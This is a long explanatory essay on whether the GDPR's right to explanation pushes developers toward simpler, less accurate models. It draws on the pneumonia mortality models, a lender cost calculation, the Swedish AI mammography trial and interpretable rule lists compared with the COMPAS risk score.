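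Member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Article 22 will stay as it is until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a common text. The Commission's version would make it easier for companies to do without human reviewers, but those that did would still be making solely automated decisions and would still have to give the explanation that CK won under Article 15. If the change is adopted, more companies may have to explain their models, because fewer will have a reason to have a person review decisions.

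## The warning that the GDPR would make deep learning illegal

While lawyers argued over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, some technologists assumed that it does and worried about the effects. Techdirt, a technology blog, wrote that the right sounded "like a decent idea" but could be tricky in practice, because people no longer fully understand why machine-learning systems decide as they do. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tweeted in January 2018 that from 25 May the EU would "require algorithms to explain their output, making deep learning illegal", as quoted by Data Science Central, a website for data scientists. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and much of AI's progress at the time came from it.

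Taken literally, the tweet was wrong even on a strict reading of the law. Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated and have serious effects, which leaves out most uses of deep learning. Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) gives the example of machine translation, where users care much more about the result than about how the software reached it.

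A year before the tweet, Domingos (2017) wrote in *Ten Myths About Machine Learning* that deep neural networks are very hard to understand but that other models are "quite intelligible", such as a rule that flags a mole as possible skin cancer if it is irregular and growing. He also wrote that the simplest model that fits the data sometimes predicts less well than a more complicated one. Together these points support a more plausible warning than the tweet, namely that developers would keep using machine learning but a duty to explain would push them towards simpler and sometimes less accurate models.

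In a blog post quoted in Synced's *GDPR Explanation vs AI Performance?* (2018), Domingos wrote that he would rather get a diagnosis from an algorithm that is 90 percent accurate and explains nothing than from one that is 80 percent accurate and explains itself. He acknowledged that other people might make a different choice and asked, "Why should the government impose the same one on everyone?"

Among 100 patients, the unexplained algorithm would diagnose 90 correctly instead of 80, but doctors could use the other algorithm's explanations to find its mistakes. If they corrected 11 of its 20 mistakes without changing any correct diagnosis, 91 patients would end up with the right one. The example also applies poorly to credit, because Domingos imagines a patient who chooses the algorithm and lives with the consequences, whereas a loan applicant has no say in which model the lender uses. The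 lender would profit from the better predictions while the applicant went without an explanation.

### The Center for Data Innovation

The most detailed warnings came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington, London and Brussels. Its *About the Center* page says it aims to promote policies that maximise the benefits of "data-driven innovation". It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and its supporters include corporations, foundations and individuals. In 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* listed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Uber and Visa among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Since ITIF's donors now include companies that the GDPR restricts, it makes sense to check the Center's forecasts against other evidence. However, the list doesn't show who the donors were in 2018, and an argument can be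 sound whoever pays for it.

More than a year before the right took effect, Nick Wallace, an analyst at the Center, called the GDPR's standard "often unnecessary and infeasible" in *EU's Right to Explanation* (2017). He thought it unnecessary because other laws already required explanations for some decisions, such as dismissals, and he saw no good reason to require one for a refused loan just because a computer made the decision. He thought it infeasible because a prediction can work without anyone knowing why. His example was SearchInk, a tool that could tell fairly accurately from pen strokes whether a handwritten name was male or female, although its developers did not know what connected the two.

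Wallace compared such tools to penicillin, which doctors have used since the 1940s although scientists are only now learning why it works so well. He wanted regulators to monitor results instead, for example by looking for signs of bias over time.

Monitoring results works well for penicillin because doctors can see whether the patient recovers. The Center's later report gives a similar example, a model that classifies a mole as cancerous. A doctor can check the diagnosis with a biopsy even if the model is a black box, so the need for an explanation depends partly on whether anyone can test the model's conclusion. By that standard, refused loans need explanations more than diagnoses do, because the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

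Two months before the GDPR took effect, *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) argued that a duty to explain decisions "would force companies to use more transparent, less accurate algorithms". Wallace and Castro reasoned that less accurate algorithms make more unfair decisions, so the right would hurt the consumers it was supposed to protect. They expected this if courts or regulators required an explanation of each individual decision. They did not object to a basic description of how an algorithm works and what data it uses, and wanted the EU to amend the GDPR so that this would be enough.

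Wallace and Castro also expected the law's vagueness to do harm by itself. They thought many companies would follow the strictest interpretation because the possible fines were so large.

### Four premises

As an objection to the right, the incentive argument has four premises:

- The duty to explain binds developers, meaning that it covers their models' decisions and that ignoring it is costly.
- Complex models are harder to explain adequately than simple ones.
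- Simple models are less accurate.
- The lost accuracy matters more than the explanations people gain.

If the duty is legally binding and complex models are harder to explain, developers have a reason to choose simple ones. If simple models are also less accurate, the right reduces accuracy. Someone could accept all this and still support the right because they think the explanations are worth the loss, so critics also need the last premise.

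In 2018 it was unclear whether the GDPR required anyone to explain individual decisions. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018), which collected experts' responses to the tweet, concluded that it probably did not, but that there was enough ambiguity "to keep lawyers busy". The CJEU has since confirmed that the duty exists, although companies can still sometimes avoid it by having a person review the software's decisions.

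Whether complex models are harder to explain depends on what counts as an explanation. According to KDnuggets, it is very hard to explain how a deep learning system works in general, but easier to identify the factors behind one decision. Wallace and Castro were more worried about the duty to explain individual decisions than about explaining the system in general, because they took it to require a precise account of how the algorithm reached each decision. The explanation KDnuggets describes is much simpler, such as telling someone who earns £30,000 and was refused a loan that they would have got it if they had earned £45,000.

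Thomas Dinsmore, who worked in product marketing at the software company Cloudera, wrote that explanations "need not influence the choice of methods data scientists use for model training", according to Synced. A company can train whatever model it likes and build the explanation into the software that turns the model's output into decisions. This only works if the explanation is true of the model, which is easier to guarantee for a statement that a different income would have changed the decision than for a list of reasons.

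The critics also disagreed about how general the trade-off is. Domingos wrote that accuracy and explainability "often" conflict, while Wallace and Castro called the conflict inherent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a myth that accuracy and explainability necessarily conflict.

### When a lender would switch

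Suppose a lender earns €50 million a year with a complex model and would earn €49 million with a simple one. Explaining the complex model's refusals costs €0.4 million a year more, and a regulator might still find the explanations inadequate and fine the lender €20 million, a risk the lender would not face with the simple model.

If the lender keeps the complex model, it can expect €49.6 million minus the chance of a fine times €20 million. With a 2 percent chance, this comes to €49.2 million, and the complex model is still the better choice. With a 4 percent chance it comes to €48.8 million, and the lender should switch. The two models are equally good at 3 percent:

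break-even chance = (extra earnings − extra cost of explaining) ÷ fine = (1 − 0.4) ÷ 20 = 0.03

The result changes a lot with the accuracy gap, measured here by what the complex model adds to earnings, and with the size of the fine:

| Extra earnings from the complex model | Fine | The lender switches if the chance of a fine is |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €20 million | above 3% |
| €3 million | €20 million | above 13% |
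| €0.3 million | €20 million | anything, even zero |
| €1 million | €2 million | above 30% |
| €1 million | €0.5 million | never high enough |

In the third row, the explanations cost more than the complex model earns, so the lender switches even without the threat of a fine. In the last row, the lender keeps the complex model even if it is certain to be fined. It would do the same if the penalty were €584,000, the sum Uber had to pay two drivers in 2023.

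A lender that reasons this way gives up the complex model only if its extra earnings are smaller than the cost of explaining it plus the expected fine. So the duty to explain is most likely to change the lender's choice when a simpler model earns almost as much. The lender would accept a large loss of accuracy only if the fine were large or likely, or if explanations were very expensive.

The €20 million in the example is the maximum fine under the GDPR for a company with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and a regulator may well impose less. The lender also has to guess the chance of a fine. If the law is vague and the lender has no idea what a court would accept, it might guess 5 percent when the true chance is 1 percent, and switch unnecessarily. A small lender might switch even at 1 percent because it couldn't survive the fine.

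Simple models can also lead to fines. D&B apparently used a simple formula in CK's case and still broke the law by not explaining it. The lender should therefore switch to the simple model only if the complex model's chance of a fine is more than 3 percentage points higher. If the chances are 15 percent for the complex model and 13 percent for the simple one, the lender can expect €46.6 million from the complex model and €46.4 million from the simple one. If it would earn €47 million, after wages, by having loan officers decide every case, it should stop automating.

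Wallace and Castro predicted that some companies would replace algorithms with human decision-makers to avoid the duty to explain, and thought that the decisions would often become less accurate and more biased. This would not work for lenders in the United States, because they must also give reasons when a loan officer refuses a loan.

The lender's calculation doesn't include the effects on applicants. Switching to the simple model costs the lender €0.6 million a year, apart from any fines, or €100 per refused applicant if it refuses 6,000 people a year. Some people who would have repaid will also lose their loans because the simple model is less accurate. Whether better explanations justify these losses is a moral question that the lender can't settle by comparing profits.

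### Human decisions are opaque too

The cardiologist Eric Topol replied to Domingos that by the same reasoning human intelligence would be illegal, since nobody can explain that either. Wallace and Castro similarly wrote that people are more like black boxes than algorithms are, because they lie, misremember, and sincerely give plausible reasons that were not the real ones. They concluded that the need for an explanation should depend on how serious a decision is, not on whether a person or a computer made it.

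If it is unfair to demand explanations only from software, the law could either stop demanding them from software or start demanding them from people too. American credit law has required explanations for decisions by both since 1976, so it is neutral in the way that Wallace and Castro recommend. A neutral rule removes the incentive to replace a model with a loan officer, but a lender that automates still has a reason to prefer a model it can explain.

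Software is also easier to test than people. A lender can check whether an applicant's sex made a difference by changing that entry and running the model again, but a loan officer can't forget the application and decide it afresh. The opacity of human judgement may therefore justify automating decisions, but it is a poor reason to excuse a company from explaining software that it can easily test.

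### Whether people are owed an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law provides. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C. The city had dismissed some of Bax's colleagues based on ratings from a complex, proprietary model, and they could find nobody to explain why. Bax asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

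Vredenburgh bases the right on "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to put their interests to decision-makers, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. Her argument covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so she does not make the distinction that Wallace and Castro criticise.

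Vredenburgh holds that such an interest can support a right only if protecting it does not require too great a sacrifice. She accepts that banning complex models everywhere would sacrifice too much, because accurate predictions can help to distribute benefits fairly. She proposes letting complex models make decisions and using simpler, general rules to explain those decisions. Experts, like the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices, would help people use these explanations free of charge.

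She gives the example of an Australian algorithm meant to detect welfare overpayments. It assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it produced false debts for seasonal workers. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

If this solution worked generally, developers could keep their complex models and the incentive argument would fail. But the Australian algorithm followed a simple rule that campaigners could describe exactly. When simple rules only approximate a complex model, some people get the wrong explanation. If the rules match the model's decisions for 95 of 100 loan applicants, they predict the wrong decision for the other five. The CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so an approximation might not satisfy the GDPR.

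Vredenburgh recognises that some models may be too complex for her solution. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or decides on entitlements, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. For other important benefits, she would accept vaguer explanations. She treats credit as an entitlement when discussing American law, so on her view a lender might have to give up a more accurate model.

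Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a decision. They examine the most popular versions of this right and conclude that the explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to achieve what people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of comparable decisions in science and social policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

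The Finnish credit case shows why it is hard to say how rare such cases are. The investigation began only after the applicant had asked for reasons and complained, although an audit could have uncovered the discrimination without an explanation to him. If people don't ask, or companies don't have to answer, many such cases may never come to light.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz question whether self-advocacy can support a general right. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be checked independently. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy, for people as well as AI, whenever the criteria for a good decision have to be discovered rather than fixed in advance. For instance, an experienced publisher may be good at choosing novels but unable to put her reasons into words. If she could choose only on grounds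 that a rejected author could check, she might choose worse ones. Cordasco and Véliz still think that people are sometimes owed a full explanation, for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

Credit is a mixed case, because a lender knows in advance what it wants to predict but has to discover which facts about a person predict it.

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that a requirement to explain AI would make AI pointless. He reasoned that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, they can automate the decision without AI. The second step does not seem to follow, because people can know that a lender should ignore an applicant's sex without knowing how much weight it should give to card use.

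Explanations can also make decisions more accurate, which weakens the premise that people lose more from them than they gain. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants played loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. They tended to avoid the AI's reasons when these could make them morally uncomfortable. According to Harvard D3, they were avoiding what the explanation might reveal about discrimination and their own pursuit of profit.

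Chan's second experiment left out the conflict over fairness, and he found that people still asked for explanations too rarely. They did not foresee how useful explanations would be when combined with their own knowledge. If an AI rates an applicant as high risk because of a two-year gap in employment, a loan officer who knows the applicant spent those years at university can correct for this, but only after learning that the gap was the reason. Lenders might therefore ask for too few explanations even for their own purposes, and a legal duty to provide them could recover some of the accuracy lost by imposing it. This depends on someone at the lender reading the explanations, not just forwarding them to applicants.

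Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, thinks people need to be able to explain the decision, not the model behind it. He would avoid AI that largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs. In other roles, he would allow opaque systems to support even high-risk decisions. A hospital or an employer could then keep its most accurate model even if it were opaque, but a lender could not use such a model to automate thousands of decisions.

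### What became of the forecasts

Deep learning remained lawful. Neither the GDPR nor the CJEU's ruling in CK's case prohibits any type of model, and the AI Act does not bar neural networks from high-risk uses.

Wallace and Castro were right about one important legal risk. They warned that someone could go to court and obtain a strict interpretation of the GDPR, just as the CJEU had found a right to be forgotten in the 1995 Directive. CK obtained something like this in 2025, but the ruling was milder than Wallace and Castro had feared. Regulators had advised that companies did "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm, and the two worried that this wording left room for someone to demand it. The Court repeated the guidance and suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough.

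They were also right that breaches could be extremely expensive, although Uber's €825 million fine was not for using complex models.

It is harder to check whether the duty led developers to choose simpler models. A year after the GDPR took effect, Castro announced in *New Report Shows GDPR Limits AI in Europe* that the law was inhibiting the development and use of AI in Europe. The Center was assessing its own forecast, and its claim concerned the GDPR as a whole. The 2018 report had discussed nine ways the law would affect AI, including restrictions on reusing data and a right to have data erased, so even a clear slowdown in European AI would not show that the duty to explain had caused it.

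A better test would compare models within the same companies. A bank that uses one model to refuse loans and another to forecast its total losses owes applicants an explanation only of the refusals. If, after May 2018, banks had simplified the models they use to refuse loans but not the ones they use to forecast losses, this would be good evidence for the incentive argument.

People sometimes cite American experience to support this warning. Data Science Central wrote that US regulators had restricted lenders and insurers to the simplest regressions and decision trees. This was at least exaggerated for lenders, some of which adopted machine learning and used new tools to explain it. In January 2018, Synced predicted that the GDPR likewise would not outlaw deep learning and might even encourage researchers to study how the models work.

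## The pneumonia model that was too opaque to use

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, then decided not to use it on patients because nobody could tell what it had learned. No law required them to explain its predictions. The case bears on two parts of the incentive argument: whether developers choose simpler models only under legal pressure, and how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

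The aim was to treat more people at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1 percent among patients a model classed as low-risk. Ideally, a doctor would also be able to work through the model on paper.

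Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) describe the main comparison in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. About 11 percent of the patients had died. They trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, using up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The neural network had roughly 600 weights, while the smallest model needed only nine facts and ten numbers.

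### How far ahead the network was

The figures people usually quote come from a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, whose first author had worked on the original project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, which means the network ranked nine more pairs of patients correctly in every hundred.

These figures evidently come from a second, smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, where the models predicted severe complications and certain emergencies as well as deaths. In the 2005 paper, the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that the way they selected its inputs had made it worse. A set of 35 readable if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network.

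On the larger set, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02. The 1997 paper used a different measure, the share of patients predicted to survive who died, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million test cases to show that any of the others differed from logistic regression. The team therefore probably gave up closer to two pairs in a hundred than nine by choosing logistic regression.

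### A true pattern that would have killed people

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule-learning method found in one of the data sets that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Doctors found this odd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern was real, though, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the others.

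Suppose that 20 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, that intensive care reduces this to 5, and that 11 of every 100 other patients die. The records contain only the death rates of 5 and 11 per 100, so a model that fits them well will predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. If doctors follow the model and send asthma patients home, 20 of every 100 will die.

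Testing the model on patients held back from training does not reveal the mistake, because those with asthma had received intensive care too. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would score worse on this test. The AUC measured how well a model predicted deaths under the care patients were already getting, but the team needed to know who could safely do without that care. The 1997 paper states the assumption that connects the two, that a hospital patient with a very low risk of dying would also have a very low risk at home, but this was false for asthma patients.

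The team reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the network must have done so too. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy, which might also lead to more aggressive treatment and so look protective. The team therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (1997), Fine, Auble and colleagues also used data on 14,199 pneumonia inpatients to build a readable system, which sorts patients into five classes.

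A post-hoc check might have found some of the network's mistakes. Changing the asthma entry and running the network again, as a lender can do with an applicant's sex, would probably have exposed the asthma pattern. Doing this for all 46 inputs would have been manageable, though it would have missed patterns that depend on combinations of inputs. A right to explanation would have helped only after the decision, if at all. A patient who learned that she would have been admitted if she didn't have asthma would know that something was wrong, but the hospital would already have sent her home.

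The story depends largely on the account Caruana and colleagues gave two decades later. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the inputs but report neither the asthma rule nor a decision to reject the network. The 1997 paper does call the network's black-box nature a weakness, because people cannot easily inspect what it has learned or add medical knowledge to it. The researchers also kept working on neural networks. In 2005 a group that still included Caruana estimated that a newer one could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States, but stressed that this needed further testing.

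That estimate relied on much the same assumption. The newer network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Five of them (1.3 percent) had a severe outcome, compared with five of the 280 patients (1.8 percent) whom doctors had treated at home, so the network looked at least as safe. But 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. With three more severe outcomes among them, the network's rate would have been 2 percent, higher than the doctors'.

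### One curve for each input

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, or GAM. It draws a curve for each input, reads off the patient's value on each curve, and adds up the results. A GA2M also includes a few pairs of inputs:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To fit more flexible curves, the algorithm builds many small decision trees that each use a single input. It then searches for pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining errors. Here it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. People can view each single-input term as a graph and each pair as a heat map. The map for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but is highest for the youngest among patients with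 cancer.

The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts the score to a probability. The baseline score is about −2.2, a risk of 10 percent. Suppose being under 50 adds about −0.25 to a patient's score and all other factors except asthma add −1.95. The score is then −4.4, and the risk of death is 1.2 percent. If asthma adds −0.3 (an invented figure), the risk falls to 0.9 percent. A doctor who treats patients at home when their risk is below 1 percent would send this patient home because of the asthma.

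A doctor looking through the graphs would see that the asthma curve goes down where it should go up. The doctor could delete the term, which would return this patient's risk to 1.2 percent, or redraw it so that asthma adds 0.5, which would raise the risk to 2 percent. Neither change affects the other curves. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

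The doctor has to supply the new value, though, since the records don't show how asthma patients would do without intensive care. Someone also has to notice the problem. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The researchers had missed both in the 1990s, even though some of their models were readable.

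The additive models were also the most accurate ones that Caruana and colleagues tested on the pneumonia data. Their second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of almost 200,000 patients for training:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
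| LogitBoost (a form of boosting) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison doesn't include the neural network. If the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, it would score roughly 0.86, the same as the GA2M. The team therefore gave up accuracy in the 1990s mostly because of the limits of the readable methods available then. The readmission model is harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient and look at those that add most to the risk.

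### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on models that people can understand. Like Wallace with penicillin, he pointed to drugs that doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked, such as aspirin and lithium. He added that convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they thought this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London called a general preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" and concluded that careful testing is what matters.

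London did not think the pneumonia case showed otherwise. The network correctly predicted that asthma patients had a low risk of dying under standard care, and hospitals could have used it to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. It would have been a mistake to use the network to decide whom to send home without testing it on that decision. London would allow an opaque model only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, and would require a trial against standard care before doctors use it.

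This diagnosis of what went wrong is good, but it gives too little weight to how the team found out. They knew that the records covered only hospital patients, and had judged it reasonable to use them anyway. They learned from a readable rule that this was dangerous for one group of patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) drew the opposite conclusion to London's. He said that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

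### The Swedish mammography trial

The best recent evidence for London's position comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers.

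The software is a neural network whose detailed training data are secret. It scores each examination from 1 to 10 and highlights suspicious areas, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of a closely related version, but it doesn't give radiologists curves to read.

Of all the cancers, including those diagnosed between screenings, screening caught 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Unlike the AUCs in the pneumonia studies, these results describe what happened when doctors used the model.

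The benefit to patients is less certain than the 80.5 percent suggests. The panel reports that screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it (6.4 versus 5.0). But the number diagnosed between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, while others might never have caused harm, and both kinds raise the detection rate. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

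The trial supports using an opaque model for this task, but it did not include a readable model, so it can't show how much accuracy would be lost by requiring one. Doctors can also check a suspicious mammogram or mole with a biopsy, but they have no comparable test of whether a pneumonia patient will be safe at home.

Even a successful trial can miss the kind of harm that worried the pneumonia team. Suppose a model prevents 30 deaths among 10,000 patients but causes 10 among those with asthma. The trial would show 20 fewer deaths overall, and the hospital might adopt the model without anyone noticing the 10 deaths it caused. With an additive model, a doctor could correct the asthma curve before the trial began.

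## A three-rule model against a commercial risk score

The pneumonia team seems to have lost little accuracy by choosing a readable model. Many researchers would have expected a larger loss, partly because of an influential essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which he invented, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods, and forests did beat single trees in his comparisons. But a single tree is only one kind of readable model, and often not the most accurate.

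In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, included a chart in its call for research proposals on explainable AI. The chart ranks types of model by how well they predict and how easily people can explain them, and the best predictors are the hardest to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin points out that the chart contains no data and that its axes have no units. Her best-known counterexample to this ranking involves a risk score used in American courts.

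### Three rules and more than 130 questions

COMPAS is commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American judges and parole boards consult its scores, which run from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. The questionnaire behind the scores has more than 130 questions, such as how often the person has moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to jail. A defendant named Loomis argued before Wisconsin's Supreme Court that using a secret score violated his right to due process.

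In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and arrest records from Broward County, Florida, and accused the software of racial bias, which Northpointe denied. The data also let researchers compare COMPAS with simpler models. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used an algorithm called CORELS to produce this one:

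1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. A reader can see its faults at once. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. It also stops predicting an arrest for someone with three prior offences when they turn 24.

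Angelino and colleagues divided the Broward data into ten parts. They ran CORELS on nine parts and tested the resulting list on the remaining one, doing this ten times with a different test part each time. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. The ten lists were nearly identical, and their predictions were correct for 66.5 percent of people on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. CORELS and COMPAS were effectively tied, because results varied by almost two percentage points between parts.

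Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 inputs. A similar model with seven inputs was 66.6 percent accurate, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Dressel told Route Fifty, in *Study* (2018), that accuracy stayed at about 65 percent even when the researchers added data or made the model more complex.

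None of these results is impressive. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, drew a sample of 1,000 people from the Broward data, of whom 48 percent were arrested again. Always predicting no arrest would have been right 52 percent of the time. Online volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants, and learned after each guess whether it was correct, were right 64 percent of the time.

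*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica made a mistake in preparing the two-year files, so they include too large a share of people who reoffended. But researchers tested the simple models and COMPAS on the same people, so the mistake does not obviously favour either.

### How CORELS finds the best list

Most algorithms for building trees and rule lists are greedy. They pick whichever question helps most at that point, then the next, and never go back to check whether a worse first question would have led to a better list. CORELS instead looks for the list with the lowest value of

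objective = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005 for the Broward data, so an extra rule was worth including only if it reduced the error rate by more than half a percentage point.

CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "more than three prior offences". These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. To avoid checking them all, CORELS starts with an empty list, adds one rule at a time, and stops extending a list as soon as it cannot lead to the best one.

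Suppose the best list so far has three rules and a 33 percent error rate. Its objective is 0.33 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.345. CORELS then reaches a partial list whose two rules already misclassify 34 percent of all the people in the data. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two did not cover, so they cannot undo these mistakes. Every list that starts this way will have an objective of at least 0.34 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.35, which is worse than 0.345, so CORELS can discard them all at once.

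Once the algorithm has checked or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. This took less than a minute on the Broward data, according to Rudin, who helped develop the algorithm.

The proof covers only rule lists made from these conditions, and only their performance on the training data. A boosted-tree model might do better, and another rule list might do better on new people. But if the best list predicts badly, the developer knows the search was not at fault and can try different conditions or another type of model.

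### Whether COMPAS is a weak opponent

COMPAS may be a poor example of a complex model. Rudin herself says that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The three-rule model's similar accuracy therefore suggests that courts gain no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy or its long questionnaire, but it doesn't test whether machine learning could do better.

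Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with more complex methods, including random forests and a form of boosting, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy on the Broward data. One reason may be that the data contained so few facts about each person. If 100 people have identical records and 35 of them are arrested again, the best prediction for all 100 is no arrest. Any model that uses only these records will be wrong about at least 35 of them, no matter how complex it is.

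Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, ran a much broader test. They used 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six categories of crime over six months and over two years. In each place they compared the best interpretable model with the best of the conventional machine-learning models. The gaps in AUC were small:

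| Data | Predictions over two years | Predictions over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.3 to 1.7 points | 0.2 to 2.6 points |
| Kentucky | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.4 to 1.5 points |

The figures give the size of each gap but not which model performed better. Even if the complex model always did, it would have ranked fewer than three more pairs of people correctly in every hundred. In Broward, the interpretable models also outperformed COMPAS on most tasks. This comparison was fairer to COMPAS because the AUC uses the full score from 1 to 10 instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

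The best interpretable models were mostly additive ones, like the pneumonia model of 2015, and were much longer than three rules. Wang and colleagues also tested very short points tables. Their table for Kentucky gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. A person with no points has a 12 percent risk of a new conviction within two years, and a person with three points has a 73 percent risk. Interpretable models in general lost little accuracy, but these tables did worse than the other interpretable models in Kentucky. On one task they even did slightly worse than the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published points system that some courts already use.

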